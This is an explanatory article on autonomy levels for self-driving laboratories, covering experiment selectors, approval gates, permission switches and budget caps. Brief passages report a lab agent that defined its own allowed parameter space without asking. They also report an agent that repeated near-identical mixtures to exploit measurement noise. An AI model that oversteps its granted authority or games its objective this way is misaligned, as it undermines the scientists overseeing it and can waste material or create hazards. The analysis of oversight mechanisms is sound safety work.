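# Autonomy levels for self-driving laboratories and the criteria for giving an experiment selector more authority

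## How a self-driving laboratory chooses and runs experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. Most working examples are in chemistry and materials science, where they do narrow jobs such as raising the yield of one reaction or finding a better battery electrolyte. A few are in biology. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays overnight with nobody in the room. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

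Garcia Martin, Radivojevic and colleagues (2022) argue in *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* that, strictly speaking, a system that needs a person to finish the cycle is not a self-driving laboratory. They concede that this standard may be too strict for present technology, so they use graded levels of autonomy instead. Several such scales now exist.

### The experimental cycle

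Chemists divide the work into four steps: design, make, test and analyse. Design means choosing the conditions of the next experiment. Making means dispensing, mixing and heating. Testing produces a raw signal from an instrument, and analysis turns that signal into a number or a judgement used in the next design.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, in which software or a machine performed every step. The system mixed food colouring to match a target. The selector, which decides which experiment to run next, chose volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and water totalling 250 microlitres. A robot arm pipetted them into one well of a plastic plate. A plate reader measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths, and software computed the distance from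 the target and passed it back to the selector. Each cycle took about four and a half minutes. A campaign, a series of experiments toward one objective under one set of limits, ran for 48 cycles and took about four hours. The group completed six campaigns without touching the equipment during any of them.

People had still chosen the task, the targets, the instruments and the rule about total volume beforehand. This is the normal arrangement. *Physical AI (2026)* describes self-driving laboratories as systems in which the objective, the workflow, the instruments and the basic way of reading the measurements are set before a campaign starts, and the software optimizes within those limits.

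Other laboratories automate only part of the cycle. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a University of Toronto study by Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), people prepared a plate of 28 wells, most of them small reactions testing different oxidants for making a dye. A language-model agent then decided the order in which to measure the wells, submitted samples to the instrument, interpreted the spectra and ranked the oxidants. "Self-driving" can therefore describe the whole cycle or only part of it, so anyone judging a claim of autonomy has to ask which steps it covers.

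### An invented example

This example uses an invented laboratory that runs a catalysed reaction in small sealed vials and tries to maximise the yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the wanted product. The selector may vary three things: the temperature, from 40 to 120 °C; the catalyst loading, from 0.5 to 5 per cent of the starting material; and the reaction time, from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A robot fills the vials and heats several at once, and an instrument measures the product. The laboratory runs 50 experiments a day, and a chemist approves each one beforehand. At two minutes each, the approvals take an hour and forty minutes a day, and the machines stop when the chemist goes home.

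### Automation and autonomy

Automation and autonomy describe different parts of the vial laboratory, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) define automation as making a process occur without human intervention. They use autonomy to mean that feedback and adaptive decisions give a system some control over how it acts. The robot filling a vial according to a script is an example of automation, while the software picking 85 °C because of what happened at 70 °C is an example of autonomy.

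Automation and autonomy can exist without each other. A robot that repeats one fixed recipe is fully automated but makes no choices; as Canty and colleagues point out, a perfectly specified process leaves no room for autonomy. A selector could also e-mail its chosen conditions to a technician who runs the reaction by hand. Canty and colleagues accept such arrangements as autonomous, since a person is sometimes more efficient than a robot at the physical work.

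A platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built to discover dye-like molecules, lets its software units insert new steps into a running workflow, such as a purification step for each reaction that worked. The platform loses fewer experiments this way, but the finished workflow may differ substantially from the one the designer proposed, and it becomes harder to follow what happened. A laboratory can let software choose a temperature without also letting it rewrite the procedure.

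### How a Bayesian optimizer chooses

The commonest selector is a Bayesian optimizer, a statistical program for finding good conditions in few experiments. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, set out the basic version. Write x for a set of conditions (in the vial laboratory, a temperature, a loading and a time) and y for the measured result. Then

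y = f(x) + ε

where f is the true response of the chemistry and ε is noise. Nobody has a formula for f. The only way to learn its value at some x is to run the experiment.

The optimizer therefore builds an approximation of f called a surrogate model. This is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over all the curves or surfaces that f might be. Before any data arrive, the distribution depends on a baseline, which is the result to expect without evidence, and a kernel, which sets how similar the results at two sets of conditions should be given the distance between them. Each measurement then rules out surfaces that fit it badly. For every untried condition, the updated distribution gives a mean μ(x), the predicted result, and a standard deviation σ(x), the uncertainty in that prediction. Farther from tested conditions, σ grows and μ returns toward the baseline, so the starting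 assumptions matter most where data are sparse. Wakabayashi and Otsuka show that a higher baseline makes unexplored regions look more promising and moves the search into them, while a lower one keeps the search near conditions that have already worked.

An acquisition function turns the forecast and the uncertainty into a choice. A standard one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

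EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)]

Because the forecast follows a normal distribution, this average can be calculated exactly. It equals (μ − y_best)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − y_best)/σ, φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

Suppose the best yield so far in the vial laboratory is 62 per cent. One candidate, close to that best vial, has a forecast of 63 with a standard deviation of 1. Another, in a remote, untested region, has a forecast of 58 with a standard deviation of 8. The nearby candidate has an 84 per cent chance of beating the record, and the remote one only 31 per cent. But the remote candidate could beat it by much more, so its expected improvement is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 for the nearby one, and the optimizer picks it. The robot runs the experiment, and the program adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate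 and repeats the calculation.

The loop needs some data to start. Qin and colleagues chose the first 12 of their 48 mixtures at random and let the optimizer choose the other 36. Campaigns can take more than 48 experiments. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report one that searched four growth conditions for carbon nanotubes and found fast-growing nanotubes within about 100 experiments.

A Bayesian optimizer of this sort can propose only points inside the search space that someone declared, so in the vial laboratory it will never propose 200 °C or a different solvent. It can propose any point within that space, including ones a chemist would refuse.

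### How a language-model agent chooses

The other kind of selector is built on a language model and works from a goal stated in words, a set of tools and a plan that it updates as it goes. It has no surrogate model or acquisition function unless it sets them up itself.

The goal in the Toronto system was to find the well with the most product within a limited number of injections into the instrument. The model could call ordinary software tools to extract peaks from a measurement, compute the mass an ion should have, search the literature and submit a sample. A database stored the plan and a record of what the agent had done. When a measurement finished, a background program copied the result into the project's files and started a new turn. The model then received the goal, the saved state and the new result as text, and generated more text, including requests to run tools. The surrounding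 software ran the tools it permitted and returned their output, until the agent had submitted another sample or stopped. Liu and colleagues had the agent re-read the saved records at every turn so that it could continue its work after a software restart.

A language-model agent chooses each experiment through the text it generates, without a formula that anyone can inspect in advance. Qin and colleagues at Livermore put an agent running on Claude Opus 5 into the same dye-mixing loop as their optimizer, with the task disguised as a puzzle about unnamed quantities. In all three campaigns, the agent began with equal parts of all the liquids, then tried each one alone. It then wrote code to fit straight lines and various saturation curves, changing the fitted model as data came in. It had access to a Bayesian optimization library but never used it. The agent matched the three targets within measurement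 error after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures, while the optimizer needed 21 and 34 for two of them and failed on the third. The difference is striking, but each method ran only once per target, so a lucky start could account for much of it.

Some selectors combine the two kinds. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a scientific goal in plain language, writes a program to run a Bayesian optimization campaign, and steps back in when the campaign needs interpretation or revision. In a campaign with several objectives on a flow-chemistry platform, it raised a reaction's yield from 30 to 59 per cent over 23 experiments in five days. This is about as close as a real system comes to the vial laboratory, and it too involves a person, a technician who must certify that the right vials are in the right places before any chemistry begins. Because a selector of this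 mixed kind can propose experiments directly and rewrite the campaign, the limits on its search hold only as well as checks outside the agent enforce them.

A language model's mistakes are more serious when it is connected to instruments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* notes that a false sentence is a nuisance, whereas a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

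### Authority and capability

A selector's authority is what it may do without approval, and its capability is what it can do well. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) illustrate the difference with employees, who may be fully able to do a task alone and still have to get approval first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same separation by treating the level of autonomy as a design decision, which the developer can set high or low while the underlying system stays the same.

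In the Toronto campaign, the agent was capable of the chemistry before it had authority to act. Early on, it tried to submit a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission to do so. The software refused, and the agent posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review. The agent later identified the best oxidant, its ranking agreed with a separate calculation from the same data, and three chemists endorsed its reading of the product's spectrum.

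In each Bayesian campaign at Livermore, a random-number generator chose the first 12 mixtures. It had authority without capability, since it had no skill at matching colours but the robot ran its choices without human approval. This was sensible because a bad choice could do little harm. Every permitted combination of food colouring and water is harmless and uses only one well and a few minutes. The worst permitted choice in the vial laboratory has more serious consequences, so giving a selector the same authority there would need some further justification.

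### What the objective leaves out

The objective is the measured quantity, or the written goal, by which the selector ranks possible experiments. A Bayesian optimizer can optimize only the quantity someone gives it, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka remark that defining this quantity sometimes matters more than the choice of algorithm. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research (2026)* gives a fuller rule for the next experiment a, which in outline maximises

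expected usefulness + η · information gained − λ · cost − κ · risk

where η, λ and κ are weights that say how much each term counts. The selector in the vial laboratory uses yield for the first term and in effect sets the three weights to zero. It still explores, but only because an uncertain vial might have a high yield.

Such an objective can omit scientific value, so an experiment can score well without teaching researchers anything. In the dye campaigns, once the agent had concluded that only noise separated it from the target, it used many of its remaining wells to repeat nearly identical mixtures, since a chance reading might score better. The objective can also omit safety. Heating a sealed vial raises the pressure inside it, but the yield doesn't reflect this until the vial bursts. It can omit feasibility too, as when the product solidifies and blocks the sampling needle, so that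 the experiment returns no number. Finally, it can omit strategic constraints from the wider organisation, such as a catalyst metal the company cannot buy in quantity or an instrument another group needs in the morning. A goal in words could mention all of these if its writer thinks of them.

For now, the chemist considers what the objective leaves out. A person who reads a proposal for two hours at 118 °C can check whether the vial will hold, whether the result would mean anything and whether enough catalyst will be left for Thursday. Removing the approval step would make the laboratory a closed loop, in which results determine the next experiment without a person approving each one. The machines could then run overnight, but without those checks, so letting them run unattended would need to be justified.

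## The published scales of laboratory autonomy

Several published scales of laboratory autonomy draw on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale for cars, which grades driving from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Unlike driving, laboratory work involves several distinct jobs, including mixing, measuring, interpreting results, choosing the next experiment and setting the overall goal. The scales differ in what they count, so the same selector can be rated 2 on one and 3 on another with no change in what it is allowed to do.

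### Hands and decisions

Beal and Rogers proposed the oldest of these scales, which Garcia Martin and colleagues adapted for synthetic biology. At level 0, people design and run every experiment and record the data. At level 1, robots take over some repetitive tasks. Level 2 mainly requires a systematic digital description of protocols and experiments, and data in a form that machines can interpret. At level 3, the system closes the experimental cycle, interprets routine analyses, and flags anomalies for people to handle. Garcia Martin and colleagues accept this level as the practical minimum for a self-driving laboratory. At level 4, people set only goals and plans, and at level 5, they set goals and receive results.

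The lower levels of this scale measure how much manual work people do, while the upper levels measure how much they decide. Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) separate the two more carefully in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*. Their scale, also from 0 to 5, grew out of a survey that the Toyota Research Institute ran in spring 2023. The institute received 102 responses from materials researchers it had recruited by email and social media, a method that Hung and colleagues warn may have biased the results.

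Hung and colleagues asked researchers which tasks they would not want to automate. Of the 54 experimentalists who responded, only 26 per cent (about 14 people) were comfortable with automating their full workflow. The others wanted to keep people involved in tasks such as forming hypotheses, interpreting data, designing experiments or adjusting a complicated experiment as it ran. Hung and colleagues were surprised that respondents also preferred not to automate tasks they saw as unsafe. People and robots usually share a room, and a robot may not recognise a hazard to the person beside it.

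Because researchers wanted different amounts of automation for different tasks, Hung and colleagues divided laboratory work into five categories:

- process execution, the physical work of the experiment
- data analysis, which applies algorithms that need no knowledge of the context
- data interpretation, which does need that knowledge
- decision-making about the next step
- communication, the links that carry information between steps

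Each level sets a minimum for every category, so the least automated category limits the grade. Hung and colleagues give the example of a study that optimized how to charge batteries. Software analysed and interpreted the data and chose what to test next, all to the standard of level 3. But they graded the work at level 2 because people had to put the cells into the cycling machine, start and stop it, and decide when the experiment was complete. A selector can therefore have a great deal of authority even when the grade is low, because the missing automation may be a robot arm. Hung and colleagues graded an automated test stand at level 3, although people still had to refill its electrolytes.

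*Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) defines its levels so that not every chat interface counts as an autonomous laboratory. At the lowest level, L1 ("Advisory"), the system proposes information or procedures, and a person selects and carries out every action. A language model that writes an excellent synthesis plan is still at L1 if a chemist does everything that follows.

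### Breadth of the question

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that markets autonomous laboratories, has published a roadmap of six levels in *What is an autonomous lab?* Level 0 is work by hand. At level 1, machines run a single protocol from end to end without anyone monitoring them, and at level 2 they run tens of different protocols at once. At level 3, scientists can submit their plans to an AI agent in ordinary language, with little programming or debugging. At level 4, scientists set only a research direction or a key hypothesis, and the agent reads the literature, evaluates earlier data and writes the plan.

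The division of labour at level 5 is the same as at level 4, but the laboratory can perform the large majority of experiments in a field such as biotechnology. Ginkgo estimates that this takes more than 100 pieces of equipment in one setup. A company could therefore move from level 4 to level 5 by buying instruments, without letting the agent decide anything new.

A Bayesian optimizer doesn't fit naturally into any level of this roadmap. People write the experimental plan up to level 3, and an agent that can read papers writes it from level 4. Kumar and colleagues describe a mobile robotic chemist that ran 688 experiments on photocatalysts over eight days in 2020. Using Bayesian search, it found mixtures six times as active as its first candidates. The robot chose its own experiments, which is more than Ginkgo's level 3 requires, but it was searching over formulations and needed no agent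 that reads papers. The invented vial laboratory would be just as hard to place.

### Human attention

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, grades them by how closely people supervise them. At level 0, a person has full control and the AI only advises. At level 1, a person must approve each step. At level 2, the AI acts while a person monitors it continuously. At level 3, "bounded autonomy", the system works alone within strict written operating limits while a person stands by. At level 4, it works independently for long periods with occasional oversight, and at level 5 it no longer depends on people.

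Of these scales, this one comes closest to measuring authority, but it also measures how closely a person supervises. Between levels 2 and 3, the person stops watching continuously and becomes available if needed. The selector might have the same permissions at both levels, but people would notice a mistake later at level 3, which matters a good deal if a sealed vial is overheating.

### Speed and interpretation at shared facilities

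Scientists who visit a synchrotron or a neutron source typically get 48 to 96 hours on an instrument. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, argues that scales for ordinary laboratories do not suit these facilities, because visitors have no time to train a selector on the instrument. His BASE scale starts with manual work at level 0 and fixed scripts at level 1, which continue even if the sample has fallen apart. At level 2 the system responds to a single number, for example by adjusting the focus to maximise a signal.

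Level 3 requires interpretation. The raw output of an X-ray or neutron detector often looks nothing like the sample, so the system has to reconstruct physical properties from it and compare them with a digital twin, a simulation of how the sample should behave. It must also do this quickly enough to act on the result. Le Houx writes the requirement as

τ_loop ≤ t_dynamics / κ

where τ_loop is the total time from reading the detector to moving the instrument, t_dynamics is the time over which the sample changes noticeably, and κ is a safety factor of at least 10. His example is a crack that grows at one micrometre per second, which the scientist wants to follow to within 100 nanometres. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, so the whole loop has to finish in 10. Sending one 100-megabyte frame over a standard network link takes about 80. A system that misses its deadline falls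 back to level 1, and a faster network could restore it to level 3 without anyone delegating a single decision.

The two highest levels concern strategy. A level 4 agent plans a campaign across several samples, and a person can veto significant changes. A level 5 system forms hypotheses, runs the experiments and updates its physical models without human intervention.

### The zero-gate definition

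*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition. It grades a system by the widest feedback loop the system can complete without a mandatory human gate, which is an intervention that the ordinary workflow cannot continue without. A required check of the protocol before the instruments start is one example. Monitoring, emergency stops, inspection after the fact and limits set at the beginning do not count as gates, as long as the system could otherwise proceed.

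Let A be the system and τ one episode of its work. The subscript d stands for one of three kinds of loop: computational (comp), physical (phys) or scientific (sci). Then

C_d(A, τ) = 1 if Loop_d(A, τ) is true and H_d(τ) = 0; otherwise C_d(A, τ) = 0

Loop_d(A, τ) is true when the system completes that kind of loop, and H_d(τ) is the number of mandatory human gates inside it. A single gate is enough to make C_d zero. The level is

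L(A, τ) = 1 + C_comp + C_phys + C_sci

C_comp equals 1 only if evidence changes something scientifically important, such as the next candidate or the decision to stop, without a human decision in between. C_phys also requires the system to design or adapt a physical experiment, run it and use the feedback. C_sci requires the system to use accumulated evidence to choose and pursue new scientific questions. Each loop requires the one before it, so the levels run from 1 to 4.

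In the vial laboratory, a chemist approves all 50 experiments each day, and one day counts as the episode. The optimizer updates its model after each result and revises its next proposal before the chemist sees it, so C_comp = 1. The robot cannot heat anything without approval, so H_phys = 50 and C_phys = 0. C_sci is also 0 because the optimizer's only objective is yield. The laboratory is therefore at level 2. Li and colleagues give the same grade to AutoLabs, a language-model system that corrects its own instructions for laboratory hardware, because a person must verify those instructions before the hardware runs them.

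Removing the approvals lowers H_phys to 0, raises C_phys to 1 and moves the laboratory to level 3, even though the optimizer, robot and chemistry stay the same. Li and colleagues call this the iterative form of level 3, because a measured result determines the next physical experiment. The stricter grade is also a poor measure of how good the supervision was, since a laboratory stays at level 2 if a chemist approves every proposal without reading it, but is at level 3 if a chemist watches every experiment, ready to stop it.

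Li and colleagues also propose a continuous measure, the number of mandatory gates divided by the number of consequential decisions. If each choice of conditions counts as one decision, the vial laboratory scores 50/50, or 1, when the chemist approves each proposal individually. If the chemist approved all 50 proposals as one batch, the laboratory would score 1/50, or 0.02. Both arrangements are level 2, but the
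 second takes much less of the chemist's time, and each vial probably gets much less scrutiny.

Li and colleagues do not fix the length of an episode, so the same laboratory can receive different grades under their definition. Suppose the chemist reviews the operating limits every morning. The review counts as a gate if an episode lasts a week, because it interrupts the work. If each day is a separate episode, the same review only sets the initial limits, and the laboratory rises to level 3. Anyone comparing two grades needs to know when each episode began and ended.

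A single successful episode would be thin evidence for a grade, so Li and colleagues define a level for the whole system as well. Let D be the domain in which it works, including its tasks, instruments, resources and safety constraints. The system's level is the highest ℓ for which

Pr[L(A, τ) ≥ ℓ] ≥ ρ

when episodes τ come from D, and ρ is a reliability threshold that someone chose beforehand. Suppose that the vial laboratory runs for 100 nights and on eight of them the work stops until a person makes a decision. It has reached level 3 on 92 per cent of nights. That makes it a level 3 system if ρ is 0.90 but not if ρ is 0.95.

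Safety enters through a separate condition,

Pr[U(A, τ) = 1] ≤ δ

where U = 1 marks an unsafe or invalid episode and δ is the highest acceptable rate of them. Keeping the two apart has an odd consequence. If a vial bursts at midnight and the robot carries on with the other vials, the night can still count towards level 3. The burst appears only in the safety condition, so a laboratory that publishes its level and omits U has left out the fact that its neighbours would most like to know.

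### One laboratory, several grades

The table applies each scale to the vial laboratory after the chemist stops approving experiments but remains on call.

| Scale | What mainly separates its levels | Grade of the vial laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Beal and Rogers, adapted by Garcia Martin and colleagues | Human hands at the bottom, decision rights at the top | 3 |
| Hung and colleagues | Human hands, decision rights and the links between steps | About 3 |
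| Kumar and colleagues | Decision rights, starting from a system that only advises | Above 1 |
| Ginkgo | Breadth of experiments, and who writes the plan | No clear place |
| *Safe-SDL* | Human attention | 3 |
| Le Houx | Interpretation of data, speed and strategy | About 2 |
| Li and colleagues | Mandatory human decisions, then breadth of the question | 3 |

The agreement on 3 is partly a coincidence, because 3 is the second-highest grade on Li and colleagues' scale, while three of the other scales have two levels above it. Le Houx would probably give a lower grade because the optimizer responds to one number, the yield. He puts a group of existing agents that use Gaussian processes, the same kind of model as in the vial laboratory, at "Level 2+".

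The grades differ more for the A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that bakes powders overnight. Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of level 5, with a scientific loop that runs entirely without human supervision. Li and colleagues accept that its measurements determine its next physical actions, which satisfies their iterative level 3, but find no evidence that it chooses objectives across campaigns or revises a scientific agenda. On *Safe-SDL*'s scale it looks most like level 3, since it works within a preset workflow and alerts a graduate student when something jams. Chemists have disputed some of the A-Lab's reported results, but none of these grades depends on whether the results were right.

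Much of the gap comes from different meanings of "hypothesis". A guess that one recipe will make a target compound better than another is a modest hypothesis, and a machine that tests such guesses does form and revise them. If the word means a new scientific question, choosing recipes for a given target falls well short. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes a similar distinction between a self-driving laboratory and an "AI Scientist", which also generates hypotheses and revises theories. By that standard, the lower grades seem to describe the A-Lab better than level 5 does.

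### The dispute over full autonomy

Authors also disagree about whether laboratories should aim for the top level. Le Houx regards it as an aspiration for laboratories that own their equipment but an "unacceptable operational risk" for shared national facilities. An agent that moves a motor too far could wreck a unique sample environment or shut down an instrument that other groups have booked. Experiments at these facilities also vary too much from one visitor to the next for unconstrained exploration to be practical. He recommends that facilities aim for levels 3 and 4. He is not entirely consistent about level 5, since he presents the A-Lab as having demonstrated it but later calls fully autonomous discovery a "theoretical horizon".

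*Safe-SDL* states that level 5 is not currently achievable because of regulation and the limitations of present AI systems, but its research roadmap places full autonomous operation with safety guarantees in years four to six. Ginkgo treats level 5 as the goal, though it expects "enormous value" well before reaching it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the scales define their top levels differently. People still set the research direction at Ginkgo's level 5 and the goals in Beal and Rogers' version. In Le Houx's version, the system forms the hypotheses. At the top of Li and colleagues' four-level scale, the system chooses the questions, which no system in their survey has done. One could therefore consistently support Ginkgo's level 5 and oppose Le Houx's.

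There is still disagreement over how much scientists want autonomous laboratories. Ginkgo cites the Toyota survey as a sign that scientists are asking for them, and attributes scientists' reservations mainly to practical problems such as integrating equipment and maintaining custom systems. Respondents did complain about those problems, but Hung and colleagues report that the biggest concerns about fully autonomous research were whether such laboratories could interpret data properly, produce hypotheses and set objectives. Integrating equipment better would not settle those concerns, and Ginkgo has a commercial reason to emphasise the problems its products address.

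### Who assigns the grade

None of these scales has an independent examiner who visits working laboratories and awards levels. A laboratory's builders can grade it themselves, or whoever devised the scale can grade it from published papers. Le Houx graded five systems or families of systems from published papers, putting three at about level 2 and two at level 3. He also proposes an outside check for future visitors, in which facilities would certify agents in simulation before letting them control instruments.

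Li and colleagues likewise grade each system on the strongest loop demonstrated in its reported evaluation. They name eight systems that have closed a physical loop. In six, including the A-Lab and the mobile robotic chemist, a measurement determined a later experiment. In the other two, Coscientist and ORGANA, feedback helped the system carry out or interpret the work it was already doing. This test is stricter than accepting a developer's label, which is why AutoLabs is at level 2 despite producing instructions ready for hardware. It still depends on developers to report every human intervention. Among the benchmarks they surveyed, Li and colleagues found none that establishes a general standard for level 3.

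They treat autonomy and competence as distinct, so they want the autonomy level reported alongside the range of tasks covered, the end-to-end success rate, the reproducibility of the results, the operating domain and the steps that require human approval. Risk needs a separate assessment, because it depends on what the system can affect, whether its actions are reversible and how much harm an error could cause.

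### What a level can license

Autonomy levels are useful for specifying and inspecting laboratories. A facility director can order equipment capable of a particular level within stated operating limits, as Le Houx hopes, and avoid paying for an "autonomous" instrument that only runs a script. A safety officer can use a grade under the zero-gate definition to determine whether any human decision remains in the loop, and so whether something else has to do the reviewer's job.

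An autonomy level can't show the officer that the replacement is good enough. The food-colouring system at Livermore and the vial laboratory without approvals would both reach level 3 on the scale of Li and colleagues, though only the vial laboratory could burst a hot, sealed container. Hung and colleagues state that their levels do not define the scope of the research, so the same level can describe a small process or an entire programme of discovery.

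A laboratory should also have different grades for different kinds of work. Le Houx would at first limit level 4 to predictable work, such as mapping how a material behaves across known conditions, and keep experiments on unknown failure modes at level 3, with a person validating the results. The same agent on the same instrument would then have more authority over predictable experiments than over unfamiliar ones.

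Permission therefore has to come from a document more specific than a grade. Li and colleagues recommend a "governance contract" that records the verified identity of the molecules, the tools and resources the system may use, the approval gates, the stopping conditions, and a trace of what happened, including any overrides. *Safe-SDL* would also require a record of incident-free operation before a system moves up a level. For the vial laboratory, such a contract would specify whether the optimizer may run for two hours at 118 °C, how much catalyst it may use, and who must agree first.

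## Approval gates and budget caps

The chemist who approves every vial in the vial laboratory acts as an approval gate, a point at which the workflow stops until a named person agrees. A laboratory can remove that gate without giving the optimizer full control, because choosing the next experiment is one of at least seven permissions that it can grant separately.

### Separate permissions

The permissions can be granted separately, as in the Toronto campaign, where a language-model agent decided the order in which to measure reaction wells. Liu and colleagues divided them roughly as follows.

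| Permission | Question in the vial laboratory | Arrangement in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Next experiment | Which conditions should the next vial have? | The agent chose the order of wells and which ones to repeat |
| Allowed space | Is 120 °C still the upper limit? | The agent drafted a list of wells and a researcher approved it |
| Method | How does the robot fill a vial and measure the yield? | The agent had to use one approved method |
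| Instrument | When may the selector use the heater? | The agent sent requests and laboratory software controlled access |
| Budget | How many vials, and how much catalyst? | The agent drafted a maximum number of injections and the researcher approved it |
| Stopping rule | When is the campaign over? | The agent could end it once it had an answer, and the researcher could end it at any time |
| Objective | Is yield the right thing to maximise? | The agent drafted it from the researcher's message and the researcher approved it |

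These permissions carry different risks. An optimizer that is only allowed to choose the next vial can waste that vial. If it is also allowed to raise the temperature limit, it could burst a vial, and if it is allowed to change the objective, it could make every later experiment pursue the wrong goal.

An agent can also use authority that nobody meant to give it. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a laboratory agent that set up a colour-mixing campaign and arbitrarily decided whether the mixing parameters were continuous or discrete. That choice determines whether an optimizer may try any value or only certain ones, so the agent defined the allowed space without asking the scientist. The protocol was correctly formatted, so a format check would have passed it. The paper's validator covered only configuration files, so it also could not catch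 the faulty Python code that the agent wrote for the optimizer.

Withholding a permission can add fairly little delay. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an agent that drafts protocols and automation scripts, while people confirm that the reagents are compatible and check instrument calibration and compliance with local quality standards. Those checks typically add hours rather than weeks.

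### The Toronto campaign, step by step

The Toronto software would run only samples that someone had registered in its database, so the campaign began with a record of each of the 28 wells. The agent then drafted the limits: the objective, the metric, the measurement method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it could use. Software checked the method against the instrument's requirements, and a card with the proposed limits appeared in the conversation. The researcher pressed "Approve", which was the only sign-off the campaign needed. Pressing "Deny" would have left the plan as a draft.

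The approval defined what the agent could do in this campaign, but the agent could act only while a separate switch was on. The researcher could turn the switch off at any time, and this took effect before the agent's next attempt to change anything.

Three programs then checked each request to measure a well. The first, in the agent process on the laboratory server, checked the emergency stop, the switch, the approved limits and the method. The second confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project. The third, on the computer that controls the instrument, checked that the method was on the approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument and that the queue had room. An error in the agent process alone would therefore not have let an unapproved method run. The injection limit seems to have had less protection, since Liu and colleagues list it only among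 the checks on the server.

The emergency stop blocks new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent until a person releases the stop. An injection already under way continues.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| Execution switch off | 1 | Agent process |
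| Campaign already exists | 2 | Agent process |
| Repeated identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
| Instrument queue full | 1 | Instrument computer |

Most of these refusals were for traffic problems, such as duplicate requests, clashes and a full queue. The campaign therefore shows that the execution switch and the traffic checks work, but it gives no example of the software refusing a request that broke the approved limits, such as one for an unapproved method, a forbidden well or an injection beyond the limit.

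All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This arrangement is attractive to someone who has to approve 50 vials a day, because one approval covered 20 injections and most of the work went on while the researcher was doing something else.

### A limit that changed outside the approval step

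About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

Raising the limit from 20 to 30 injections had no practical effect, because the campaign used exactly 20, 16 on wells not yet measured and four on repeats. But a limit that can be changed by editing a record protects only against people or software without permission to edit it. Liu and colleagues say that the agent cannot change its own limits, and a person requested this change. The approval card still showed 20 while the software enforced 30, so an auditor who relied on the card would have underestimated the agent's authority.

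The limit also did not cover 12 of the instrument's 32 injections. Eleven came before the approval, and one was a blank sample during method development.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the campaign, so neither has been tested in physical operation. The checks also cover only operational matters, not whether a proposed experiment is chemically hazardous. This second gap mattered little here because the agent only chose which finished sample to inject, but it would matter much more in the extension Liu and colleagues plan next, where the agent would choose what to mix.

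### What a budget cap bounds

A budget cap is a fixed ceiling on experiments, material, instrument time or money that the selector cannot raise. If N is the largest number of experiments allowed and c_max is the most that any one of them can cost, then

total loss ≤ N × c_max

The cap limits the loss however bad the selector is, and whether or not anyone notices a problem. Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes of instrument time per injection in their simulations. At that rate, a completely useless campaign would waste at most 5 hours under the original limit of 20 injections and 7.5 hours under the limit of 30.

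Suppose that each vial in the vial laboratory costs £6 plus £2 for every percentage point of catalyst, for a total of between £7 and £16. At six on a Friday evening, the sampling needle starts to leak and every yield reads too low. The optimizer keeps searching, and the robot runs five vials an hour until the chemist returns at eight on Monday morning. That is 310 vials in 62 hours, which could cost up to £4,960. If every vial cost £16, a £900 cap would stop the campaign after 56 vials, at £896, even if nobody discovered the leak.

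Capping spending directly is better than capping the number of vials. A limit of 56 vials gives the same protection against the worst case, but it would end a campaign of the cheapest vials after only £392 of spending. The software must also count each vial when it accepts the request. If it waits until a vial is finished, and the robot heats eight at once, seven uncounted vials could take the total £112 over the cap.

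Even a properly enforced cap limits only the quantity it counts. If the company believes the false yields and builds a production process around them, it could lose far more than £900. A cap stops good campaigns as well as bad ones, and the replays of the Toronto data suggest that its size can change how an agent searches.

A cap does much less to limit the harm from a single experiment. Suppose the chemist adds concentrated hydrogen peroxide to the reaction. As the peroxide breaks down, it can release about a hundred times its volume of oxygen. Each vial has 5 millilitres of empty space and can withstand 10 atmospheres of extra pressure. The usual dose of 0.1 millilitres could release 10 millilitres of gas and add about 2 atmospheres. The laboratory caps the whole campaign at 5 millilitres of peroxide, enough for 50 vials.

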